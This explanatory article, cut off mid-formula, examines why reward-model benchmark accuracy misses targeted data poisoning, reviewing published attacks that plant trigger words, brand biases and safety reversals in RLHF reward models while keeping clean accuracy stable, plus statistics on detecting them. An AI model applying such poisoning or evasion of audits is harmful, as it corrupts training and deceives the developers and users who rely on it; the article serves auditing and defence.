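# Why clean accuracy on reward-model benchmarks misses targeted poisoning

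## Reward models, their benchmarks and what targeted poisoning changes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers as people want. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often. People don't check most of these scores, so the policy can learn the reward model's errors.

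Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the higher score to whichever of two responses people prefer. Researchers who have deliberately corrupted reward models report that this agreement can barely change even when the model wrongly scores the content they targeted. This is possible because of what reward models learn from and what their tests contain.

### From preference pairs to a score

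Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred response. The label may come from a human rater, an automatic check such as a known answer, or another language model acting as judge. Some public datasets take it from online behaviour. For its poisoning experiments, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which has about 349,000 training pairs based on up- and down-votes on Reddit replies.

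To turn pairs into a scoring function, most developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that y₁ wins, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of

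$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over the dataset. A pair that the network already ranks correctly by 3 points contributes a loss of about 0.05, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 points contributes about 3.05. The size of each correction is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), a factor that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a built-in way of concentrating on hard examples. Pairs that contradict the current scores therefore pull hardest, whether the label is right or wrong.

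The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a raw score of 4.5 means nothing on its own. Margins also can't be compared across reward models, because each model defines its own scale. For this reason, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 models but used margins only within each one.

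The network is normally a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Generative reward models instead write out a judgment in words. *RRC* (2026) trained both types on the same preference data and found the generative type clearly better at ranking responses, though most of that advantage disappeared when it supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. From here on, "reward model" means the single-score type.

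Once trained, the reward model can steer a policy in more than one way. In best-of-N, a developer samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, either to show it to the user or to train on it. Baumgärtner and colleagues did the latter: they sampled 32 responses per prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the winners and repeated the cycle three times. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead update the policy π gradually, in order to raise

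$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀ and β sets its strength. Under either method the policy receives a number and no reasons. Five points for a clear explanation and five points for a flattering mention of somebody's product have the same effect on it.

### Clean accuracy

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" The chosen response is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water", and the rejected one is "About two minutes". A reward model gives them 2.3 and 0.6. The margin is 1.7, the implied probability that people prefer the first response is 85%, and the comparison counts as correct. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unpoisoned comparisons that come out this way:

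$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\,\big].$$

Here D is the test set, and the bracket is 1 when the chosen response scores higher and 0 otherwise. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so scores of 0.61 and 0.60 would also have counted as correct. Suppose a second reward model is identical except that it adds five points to any response that praises a certain brand of eggs. It also returns 2.3 and 0.6 on this pair, because neither response names the brand. Its accuracy is the same as the first model's on any test set in which the brand never appears.

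### What the public leaderboards contain

The first widely used leaderboard, RewardBench, applies this measure to 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, grouped into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Its maintainers have frozen it, and they warn in its Hugging Face documentation that many of the top models had been trained on contaminated data.

Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased queries written by humans. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with four responses, only one of them correct, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores that one above the other three. Random guessing therefore yields 25%, compared with 50% in the pair format.

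| Domain | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart | Score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | free of hallucinations and basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | reaches the right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as the request warrants | 96.7 |
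| Focus | 495 | stays on the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

Ties is the only domain in the benchmark where the size of a margin matters. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", every valid answer should outscore every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should exceed the spread among the valid ones. The headline score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt on precise instructions counts about three times as much as one in Focus.

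The model in the table, from the Chinese company Skywork AI, averages 84.1. Comparisons published in 2026 still list it as the best open single-score model. Its paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), also reports 86.5 for an experimental version trained on more data. The higher scores among recent systems come from general language models that judge responses against written criteria: 85.0 in *Skill-RM* (2026), 85.1 in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) and 90.7 in *Open Rubric System* (2026).

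*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 on chat, 441 on safety, 529 on mathematics and 228 on code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so the reward model cannot simply recognize the stronger writer. Each response comes in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong response has the more attractive style. Many models score below chance on these. One trained for *Patterning in Practice* (2026) scored 87.6% on the easy comparisons and 42.4% on the hard ones. The Skywork model scores 86.5% on the hard ones and 92.8% overall.

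Both benchmarks sort their prompts by skill. Neither has a category for the company, person or political cause a response mentions, and they could not include a trigger phrase that only an attacker knows.

### Targeted poisoning and its neighbours

In targeted poisoning, an attacker corrupts preference data so that a reward model trained on it misjudges content the attacker chose but behaves normally on everything else. The attacker may add preference pairs or reverse the labels of existing ones. Three other defects can cause similar behavior.

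Random label noise is the most common. Preference data comes from many sources and often carries the labels of language models, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes, and plenty of those labels are wrong. When the Skywork team filtered 40 million public pairs it set 14 million aside, and then found that adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed improved the reward model. But scattered errors do limited harm. If a fraction ε of labels flips at random, a response that people prefer with probability p wins in the data with probability p′, where

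$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

If labels are flipped at random at a rate ε below one half, the preferred response still wins more often than not, so the margins shrink but a reward model with enough data can still learn the correct ranking. A poisoner instead concentrates the errors. If 500 of 100,000 pairs concern one brand and the poisoner reverses 400 of them, the error rate over the whole dataset is 0.4%, too small to notice against ordinary noise. Within the brand it is 80%, so the factor 1 − 2ε, which scales the margin, becomes −0.6, and a reward model that can distinguish the brand from other topics will learn the reverse of people's preferences about it.

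Reward models also pick up biases that nobody planted. In an example from *RM-Bench*, a public reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with a wrong technical term, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. Length often correlates with quality in human choices, and the model had learned to reward length. Raters who prefer answers that agree with them would teach a model to reward flattery in the same way. Averages can hide these unplanted biases too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found leading reward models that scored against stereotypes on race and religion but in favour of them on gender and profession, so the overall bias figure was near zero.

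Accidental biases differ from poisoning in intent, which an auditor cannot see. They may also spread differently. Among the top 20 models on the original RewardBench, Liu and colleagues counted 16 that shared a base model or had very similar training data. An accidental bias in one model is therefore likely to appear in others, so a bias found in only one model is more suspicious. This is weak evidence, however, because a poisoned public dataset could affect just as many models.

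Attacks made after training do not change the reward model. The attacker searches for odd strings or phrasings that the finished model happens to overrate and puts them into responses. Such weaknesses arise by accident and can occur even when the training data is clean. An attacker who poisons the training data creates a weakness deliberately, and a policy can encounter it during ordinary optimization without further help from the attacker.

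### Three kinds of target

Poisoners have aimed at different things, and a test that exposes one kind of target can be useless against another.

An attacker may target content in the response. Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six names, among them Coca Cola, Pfizer and Planned Parenthood, and tried to make the reward model favour responses that mention one of them with a chosen sentiment, positive or negative. In effect, the corrupted score is r(x, y) plus a bonus whenever y mentions the name with that sentiment. The attack needs no special prompt, so the bonus can apply to a question on any topic.

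An attack may instead use a trigger in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr (2024), as described by Baumgärtner and colleagues, added a trigger word to prompts and paired it with harmful responses, which made the final policy more likely to drop its safety training when the word appeared. Raising the scores of all responses equally leaves the margin between them unchanged, so a trigger has to change which response scores higher. The poisoning therefore shows only when both the trigger and a suitable pair of responses are present.

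The target may also be a whole category of judgment, such as safety. The poisoned reward model then scores compliance with dangerous requests above refusal, even when the prompt contains no special name or code word. Leaderboards include prompts that test this. Safety makes up one sixth of the RewardBench 2 average, so a complete reversal would be obvious. A partial reversal, or one confined to a narrow type of request, is much harder to see.

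### The auditor's position

Many people who use a reward model did not train it. The first generation of Skywork reward models had over 750,000 downloads by July 2025, according to TechIntelPro's *skywork unveils reward v2 models with 40m preference dataset*. Researchers use such models directly in training runs. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used an off-the-shelf Skywork model to train one of its comparison policies.

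An auditor in this position has the reward model's weights, and so can score any number of prompts and responses, read the internal activations and, with some computing power, train a small policy against the scores. The auditor may also have a clean reference model for comparison, meaning a similar reward model that the auditor believes is unpoisoned, though that belief needs separate evidence. The training data may be missing. The auditor does not know whether there is a target, what it is, or what kind of target to look for.

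Even with the data, poisoning would be hard to find. Skywork's pairs come from more than 40 public sources and are far too numerous for anyone to read. Baumgärtner and colleagues also judged their poisoned pairs difficult to detect, because the planted replies were so close to the genuine preferred replies in wording and meaning.

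## What poisoning studies report about clean accuracy

To measure how poisoning affects a reward model, researchers train one model on a public preference dataset and another on the same dataset with pairs added or labels reversed, keeping everything else the same. They then test both models on ordinary comparisons that neither saw in training, to measure clean accuracy, and on comparisons built around the attack's target, to see whether the attack worked.

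Four studies from 2023 and 2024 report both clean accuracy and the share of target comparisons ranked as the attacker wanted, for reward models that score text. In most of their experiments, poisoning changed clean accuracy by two points or less, while the attacker's share usually rose by 25 points or more. Some of the changes in clean accuracy look like noise, some are small but recur, and a few are large enough to notice.

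### Attacks that leave clean accuracy where it was

Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1%) to the Stanford Human Preferences data (SHP). They also added 2,000 (4.6%) to the about 44,000 pairs in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between assistant replies. They trained a separate reward model for each combination of six names and two sentiments, so every figure below for poisoned models is an average over twelve models. A "target response" mentions the chosen name with the chosen sentiment.

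| Which response should score higher | HH-RLHF, clean model | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean model | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over rejected (clean accuracy) | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Target response over rejected | 57.7 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 94.7 |
| Target response over preferred | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |
| Target response over one with the opposite sentiment | 49.7 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 91.7 |
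| Preferred over a mention with the opposite sentiment | 77.8 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 70.9 |

The hardest test of the attack is comparing target responses with originally preferred ones, because the training data contained no such pairs. It showed both kinds of response being preferred over the same rejected replies. When the researchers compared the two directly, the poisoned reward model scored the target response higher almost nine times in ten.

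The final figures for the two datasets differ by only two points, but the clean models started from very different rates. On SHP, the clean model already scored the target response above the preferred one in 64.7% of cases. A language model had written the target responses and Reddit users had written the originals, so the clean model may have favoured the more polished text. Poisoning therefore added about 25 points on SHP and about 66 on HH-RLHF. Without a clean reference model, an auditor who found the 89.8% rate on SHP could not tell how much of it came from an attack.

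Clean accuracy also did not indicate how strong an attack was. On HH-RLHF, models poisoned to favour positive mentions scored the target response above the preferred one 95.2% of the time, compared with 80.4% for negative mentions. The rate was 71.4% for negative mentions of Coca Cola, one of the weaker cases. Average clean accuracy was nearly the same for the two sentiments, at 71.8% and 71.9%.

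In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two responses. They added a trigger word to the prompt and reversed the label in a fraction of the training conversations. They then tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once as written and once with the trigger in every prompt, and measured accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the safer response scored higher.

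| Share of data poisoned | 7B model, clean prompts | 7B model, with trigger | 13B model, clean prompts | 13B model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

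The smallest dose, 212 conversations, cut accuracy under the trigger from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. All six poisoned 7B models had higher clean accuracy than the unpoisoned one, by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Among the 13B models, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.4. Clean accuracy showed no relation to the dose. Between doses of 0.5% and 10%, it changed by 0.4 points in the 7B model and 0.2 in the 13B model.

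Accuracy under the trigger levelled off at about 28% because the trigger was already reversing almost every ranking. Reversing every ranking would also turn the model's mistakes into correct answers, so a model that is right 74.1% of the time on clean prompts would be right 25.9% of the time with the trigger. The 7B model with 10% poisoning scored 27.2%, which is close to full reversal.

Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the conversations with the most harmful responses, or only conversations on a single topic, such as murder. Clean accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 74.8% in all of these attacks. On a test set covering harmful requests in general, the single-topic attack lowered accuracy under the trigger to 54.4% with 0.5% of the data poisoned and to 36.3% with 1%. The reward model had evidently extended the reversal beyond the poisoned topic. Six other trigger strings, one of them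 a single token, gave similar results.

### Small drops that recur

Other attacks do seem to reduce accuracy slightly. An appendix to *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that add a trigger to the response, either a short exclamation or a fixed sentence. The attacks altered 1% of the training examples in four datasets, which covered Stack Exchange answers, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. The first four columns below give clean accuracy. Attack success is the share of comparisons in which the response people had rejected scored higher once it carried the trigger, averaged over the datasets.

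| Model and trigger | Stack Exchange | Translation | Summaries | Tweets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1B), no poisoning | 61.3 | 65.9 | 74.8 | 78.8 | not given |
| GPT-2, word | 60.1 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 77.6 | 86.2 |
| GPT-2, sentence | 60.2 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 76.9 | 89.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, no poisoning | 67.0 | 70.9 | 79.8 | 83.5 | not given |
| LLaMA-7B, word | 66.5 | 70.1 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
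| LLaMA-7B, sentence | 65.1 | 68.9 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 88.4 |

Clean accuracy fell in 15 of the 16 poisoned cases, by between 0.5 and 3.0 points and by 1.5 on average. The exception is LLaMA-7B on tweets with the sentence trigger, where it rose by 5.2 points. No other result changed that much, so the figure may be a misprint. It brings the attack's average across the four datasets to 75.2%, only 0.1 points below the clean model's 75.3%, even though the same attack lowered accuracy by about 1.9 points on each of the other three datasets.

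If poisoning had no effect and each case were an independent coin toss, 15 or more falls out of 16 would happen about once in 3,900 tries. The cases are not independent, because the two attacks on each model share a test set and a clean baseline. If the clean model did well by chance, both attacks would appear to lower accuracy. Even so, such a consistent pattern suggests that these triggers did reduce accuracy somewhat. The researchers could detect the drop because they had trained a clean model on the same data. A person who downloads a reward model with 66.5% accuracy does not know that the clean version scored 67.0%.

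Shen and colleagues do not report an attack success rate for the clean models, which makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is. A model with 75% clean accuracy scores the rejected response higher in a quarter of ordinary comparisons, so the poisoned models' success rates of 82% to 91% are better compared with 25% than with zero. The baseline would be higher still if clean models also favoured the trigger phrases.

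The main experiments in the same paper, which involve no attack, suggest that ordinary accuracy changes little even when a reward model changes a lot. The researchers paired prompts that look alike but need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour mixing. They checked whether the model scored each prompt's own answer above the other prompt's. Extra training on such examples raised the success rate on this check from 53.6% to 64.2%, while accuracy on the original test sets rose from 75.6% to 76.6%.

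In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose a broader target, response length. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators had marked the safer of two responses. They reversed 5% of the labels, always in favour of the longer response. Clean accuracy here is safety accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the safer response scores higher. Length accuracy is the share in which the longer response scores higher. Their method, RankPoison, selects pairs whose reversal should do little harm to safety accuracy, and they compared it with reversing eligible pairs at random. In a further experiment, they reversed labels only on questions that begin with "How", which made that word the trigger.

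| Reward model | Tested on | Safety accuracy | Length accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | all comparisons | 69.9 | 41.5 |
| Random reversal | all comparisons | 69.9 | 46.1 |
| RankPoison | all comparisons | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| Clean | "How" questions | 71.0 | 32.9 |
| RankPoison with trigger | "How" questions | 60.2 | 64.8 |
| Clean | other questions | 69.7 | 43.6 |
| RankPoison with trigger | other questions | 70.1 | 44.3 |

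Without a trigger, the length attack was milder than those on names or safety. The clean model tended to score shorter responses higher, and poisoning removed that tendency but did not make the model favor longer responses. Safety accuracy fell by one point. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on HH-RLHF, length accuracy rose by 10.5 points and safety accuracy by 0.7.

Nearly unchanged safety accuracy was not a reliable sign that the policy would be safe. Random reversal lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by less than 0.1 points, but a policy trained against that model gave harmful answers to 13.7% of test prompts, compared with 7.4% for a policy trained against the clean reward model.

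In the experiment with "How" questions, safety accuracy fell by 10.8 points on those questions and rose slightly on the others. The paper reports the two groups separately, but we can estimate from the clean model's length accuracy on each group and overall that "How" questions made up about 19% of the test. Safety accuracy across all questions would therefore have fallen from about 70.0% to 68.2%, a drop of less than two points. Because "How" is a very common way to begin a question, the same loss on a rarer type of question would lower the average even less.

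### Attacks with a visible cost

Poisoning sometimes lowers clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues dropped the step that protects safety accuracy, safety accuracy fell from 69.9% to 65.8%, while length accuracy ended only 1.5 points higher than with the step. When they kept the step but chose the pairs with a content-moderation model instead of a clean reward model, safety accuracy fell to 65.4%. Clean accuracy therefore stayed stable partly because the attackers worked to protect it. Researchers who publish attacks have good reason to make them hard to notice, so their results are better evidence about careful attackers than about clumsy ones.

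The biggest losses in clean accuracy come from a related kind of evaluator, language models that write out a judgment, mostly feedback followed by a score from 1 to 5. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned such models by altering 10% of the training data so that a response containing a trigger would get the top score, or the bottom score if it came from a competitor's model. They measured clean accuracy by counting how often the judge's score exactly matched GPT-4o-mini's on responses to 80 prompts.

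The unpoisoned judge agreed 42.5% of the time. Across 18 combinations of trigger, attacker's access and goal, the poisoned judges' agreement ranged from 20.0% to 55.0%. The paper reports an average loss of 2.56 points, but the rows of its main table give an average loss of about 5.5. With 80 prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 5.5 points, so many of the individual changes could be chance, though the fall to 20.0% is less likely to be. In the most successful of the attacks meant to promote the attacker's own model, agreement rose from 42.5% to 45.0%, while the share of the attacker's responses that received the top score rose from zero to 93.8%.

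Clean accuracy fell more for judges that pick the better of two responses. It dropped from 78.8% to 53.8% in the attack that raised the win rate of the attacker's model from 22.5% to 95.0%. Tong and colleagues attribute the drop to the labels they reversed, which changed the overall balance of answers in the training data. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the drop. The researchers also poisoned a guard model, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Its clean accuracy was 92.72% before and 92.74% after, while the rate at which it passed unsafe prompts containing the trigger rose from 45.0% to 82.9%.

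These systems learn to generate text or assign categories, while a reward model learns only the difference between two scores, so the 25-point loss does not transfer directly to reward models. Still, the loss shows that clean accuracy does not always remain stable under poisoning. Stability depends on the task, which examples the attacker alters, and whether the model can learn the target as an exception without disturbing the rest of what it has learned.

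Researchers have also poisoned reward models that score pictures. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BadReward, in which the attacker submits altered pairs of images that look normal to annotators. The researchers measured success by how often the image generator produced the target feature after optimization. In one early experiment with 3% of the data poisoned, the share of pictures of old people that included eyeglasses rose from 11% to 100% on prompts used in training, and from 10% to 89% on new ones. These figures describe the generator's output, so they cannot be compared with the reward-model accuracies above.

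### Held-out data and public leaderboards

All four studies of text reward models measured clean accuracy on held-out portions of the datasets they had poisoned. None reports a poisoned reward model's score on RewardBench or another public reward-model leaderboard. Three date from 2023, before RewardBench existed. Tong and colleagues used prompts from a public benchmark, MT-Bench, but only to obtain responses for their judges to score.

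The claim that poisoned reward models would pass a leaderboard is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on the target. It is fairly safe for a brand name or a secret trigger, because leaderboards hardly test for either. The main uncertainty is damage outside the target. Leaderboard prompts differ from the training data more than a held-out portion of that data does, so small disturbances like those Shen and colleagues observed could be larger or smaller on a leaderboard. None of the experiments described here measured this. The inference does not extend to a target as broad as safety, such as in the SAFER experiments, which corrupt safety labels.

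*BenchDoor*, published in October 2026, describes poisoning that raises benchmark scores. This is a general reason to distrust high scores, but the paper covers language models, so it does not fill the gap in evidence on reward models.

The reward models in these experiments are also old and weak by current standards. The largest has 13 billion parameters, which is still a normal size, but most of the clean models agreed with the human labels only 60% to 80% of the time. The Skywork model's 92.8% on RM-Bench comes from a different test, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the older models made more ordinary errors, among which a small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. However, a more capable model might learn a trigger with less effect on its clean accuracy. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, the word trigger lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.6 points for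 GPT-2 and 0.7 points for the much larger LLaMA-7B. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### Whether an attacker could reach the data

Shen and colleagues questioned whether attacks like theirs are feasible against real reward models. They noted that the attack requires access to the training data and that most institutions "meticulously select and safeguard their data".

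Much preference data is public. Baumgärtner and colleagues pointed out that developers commonly train on datasets released by others because human labels are expensive. An attacker could post on Reddit, the source of the SHP dataset. Citing earlier research on web data, Tong and colleagues note that an attacker could also buy an expired web address that a published dataset still lists and put new content on it.

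An attacker who can plant text may not control its label, however, and experiments on judges indicate how much this matters. Tong and colleagues tested three levels of attacker access, using the same rare word as the trigger. An attacker who could alter responses but not their scores raised the share of top scores from zero to only 1.25%. One who could also alter the scores raised it to 25.0%, and one who could also choose which examples to alter raised it to 93.8%. Someone who can only post on websites is closest to the lowest level of access.

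Annotators have more control. In the process that produced HH-RLHF, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two responses, so a malicious one could supply both the trigger and the false label. Rando and Tramèr added that companies may learn from feedback that millions of untrusted users give through chat products. Searching for harmful text would not expose the attack, because a safety dataset is supposed to contain it. But Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the trigger carried over to the policy reliably only at about 5%, which they thought might be impractical. About 3% was enough when they poisoned a single topic or trained for longer.

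Other assumptions also favour the attacker. RankPoison chooses its pairs from the entire dataset, which a single annotator would not normally see, and Wang and colleagues described their setting as a worst case. Both they and Baumgärtner and colleagues used ordinary words and names as triggers, partly because they observed that odd words are easy to find in training data. Scale may be another obstacle if an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the pairs rather than a fixed number, which these studies do not settle. The Skywork team kept about 26 million pairs after filtering, so 0.5% of its data would be 130,000 pairs. When Rando and Tramèr trained a policy for twice as long at 3% poisoning, it saw more triggered prompts than one trained once at 5%, yet the trigger had a weaker effect. They concluded that the share probably matters more than the number.

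Duan and colleagues examined how image preferences are collected, stage by stage. Platforms test annotators on questions with known answers and give each annotator a trust score. The BadReward images are meant to pass these checks, because honest annotators should prefer them and no label has to be false. An attacker would still need to get the images into the annotation queue, and the paper calls access to the workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

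Careful data handling also protects only the organization that does the training. Tong and colleagues consider a user who downloads poisoned weights. Whoever released them could have controlled every pair and label, so the limits on annotators and website owners no longer apply. The objection by Shen and colleagues therefore applies most to a company that collects its own preferences and trains its own reward model, and least to someone who downloads one from a public repository because of its high benchmark score.

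## How small a drop aggregate accuracy can detect

Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary comparisons correctly with probability a, and comparisons that involve the target with probability b. If a share q of a benchmark's comparisons involve the target, the model's expected accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b = a - q\,(a-b).$$

Suppose a fraction q of a benchmark's comparisons contain the trigger, and a poisoned model has accuracy a on the clean comparisons and b on the triggered ones. A clean model with accuracy a on both would score a, so poisoning lowers the score by q(a − b). For Rando and Tramèr's 7B model with 10% poisoning, a was 74.1% and b was 27.2%, a gap of 46.9 points. If 1% of the benchmark's prompts contained the trigger, the model's accuracy would fall by 0.47 points. Even a model that got every triggered comparison wrong would lose only 0.74 points.

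The formula leaves out any damage that poisoning does to accuracy on ordinary comparisons. If that accuracy falls by s, the total drop is q(a − b) + (1 − q)s, and when q is small nearly all of it comes from s. The losses of about 1.5 points that Shen and colleagues measured were of this kind, because their ordinary test pairs did not contain the trigger. An auditor who sees such a drop has noticed a side effect that a more careful attacker might avoid.

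### Standard error and power

A measured accuracy depends partly on which comparisons happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the accuracy on the draw and the accuracy on the whole population. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

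$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p is the accuracy and n the number of independent comparisons. At 73% accuracy and 2,200 comparisons, roughly the situation of Rando and Tramèr, the standard error is 0.95 points. About 95% of such tests would give a result within 1.9 points of the population figure.

Language models that sample their answers add a second source of noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most instability on tests of 30 and 40 questions. A single-score reward model avoids this noise because it gives essentially the same score every time, so reducing its error requires more comparisons rather than repeated runs.

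Suppose an auditor knows that the clean accuracy is exactly 73% and wants a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The auditor should raise the alarm when measured accuracy is more than 1.645 standard errors below 73%, which with 2,200 comparisons means below 71.4%. A poisoned model with a true accuracy of 72% would score that low only about 28% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect of a given size is the test's statistical power.

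Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power. That requires a true drop of about 2.49 standard errors, of which 1.645 reach the alarm threshold and 0.842 leave room for bad luck. Solving for n gives

$$n \approx \frac{2.49^2\;p(1-p)}{\text{drop}^2} = \frac{2.49^2\;p(1-p)}{q^2\,(a-b)^2}.$$

Detecting a 1-point drop from 73% accuracy takes about 12,000 comparisons. The next table assumes that accuracy falls by 50 points on the target and stays the same elsewhere.

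| Target share q | Drop in overall accuracy | Comparisons needed | Of these, on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 490 | 49 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 49,000 | 490 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 4.9 million | 4,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 points | 490 million | 49,000 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough | 0 |

Because q is squared, detecting the same damage to a target that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Ten times as many of these are target comparisons. More are needed because ordinary comparisons add noise but no information about the target, and the aggregate includes more of them per target comparison as q shrinks.

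With 2,200 comparisons, the auditor can detect a drop of about 2.4 points or more with at least 80% power. A 50-point fall on the target would be detected that reliably only if the target made up almost 5% of the test. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for tests of video models, effects below the limit are sometimes found but more often missed. If the target makes up only 0.1% of the test (q = 0.1%), however, the chance of an alarm is 5.6% for the poisoned model and 5% for a clean one, so the auditor would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

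Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two language models takes 969 questions, under somewhat more favourable assumptions than those above. That is a sensible size for deciding which of two models is better in general, but detecting a 1-point difference would take nine times as many questions.

Counting comparisons can also overstate the size of a test. RM-Bench makes nine comparisons for each of its 1,327 prompts, or 11,943, which seems almost enough to detect a 1-point drop from 73%. But a reward model that handles a prompt badly may get several of its nine comparisons wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results in the same group. On a mathematics benchmark that repeats each question in several languages, he found that the clustered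 standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. At the same ratio, RM-Bench's 11,943 comparisons would be worth about 3,400 independent ones.

### Targets that the benchmark does not contain

For a secret trigger, q is normally zero. The poisoned model then has the same expected accuracy as the clean one, apart from side effects, and even a benchmark of a billion comparisons would not distinguish them. Error bars do not help, because they measure only the variation that comes from sampling questions from a population. If no prompt in that population contains the trigger, a narrow error bar means only that the benchmark has precisely estimated an accuracy the attack did not change.

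A benchmark can also miss targets that occur naturally. If a brand comes up in one of every 10,000 prompts that people write, a random sample of 1,865 prompts, the size of RewardBench 2, has a 17% chance of including it at least once. Benchmark designers don't sample at random, but selecting prompts for factuality or mathematics doesn't make a particular brand more likely to appear.

### Ten pairs aimed at the target

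If the auditor knows the target, a tiny test can be enough. On HH-RLHF, the clean reward model of Baumgärtner and colleagues scored the target response above the preferred one 22% of the time, and the poisoned models did so 88% of the time. Suppose an auditor writes ten different prompts, pairs a good ordinary response to each with one that praises the brand, and counts how often the reward model scores the praise higher. A clean model should do so about twice and a poisoned one about nine times. If the auditor raises the alarm at six or more, the chance of an alarm is

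$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k},$$

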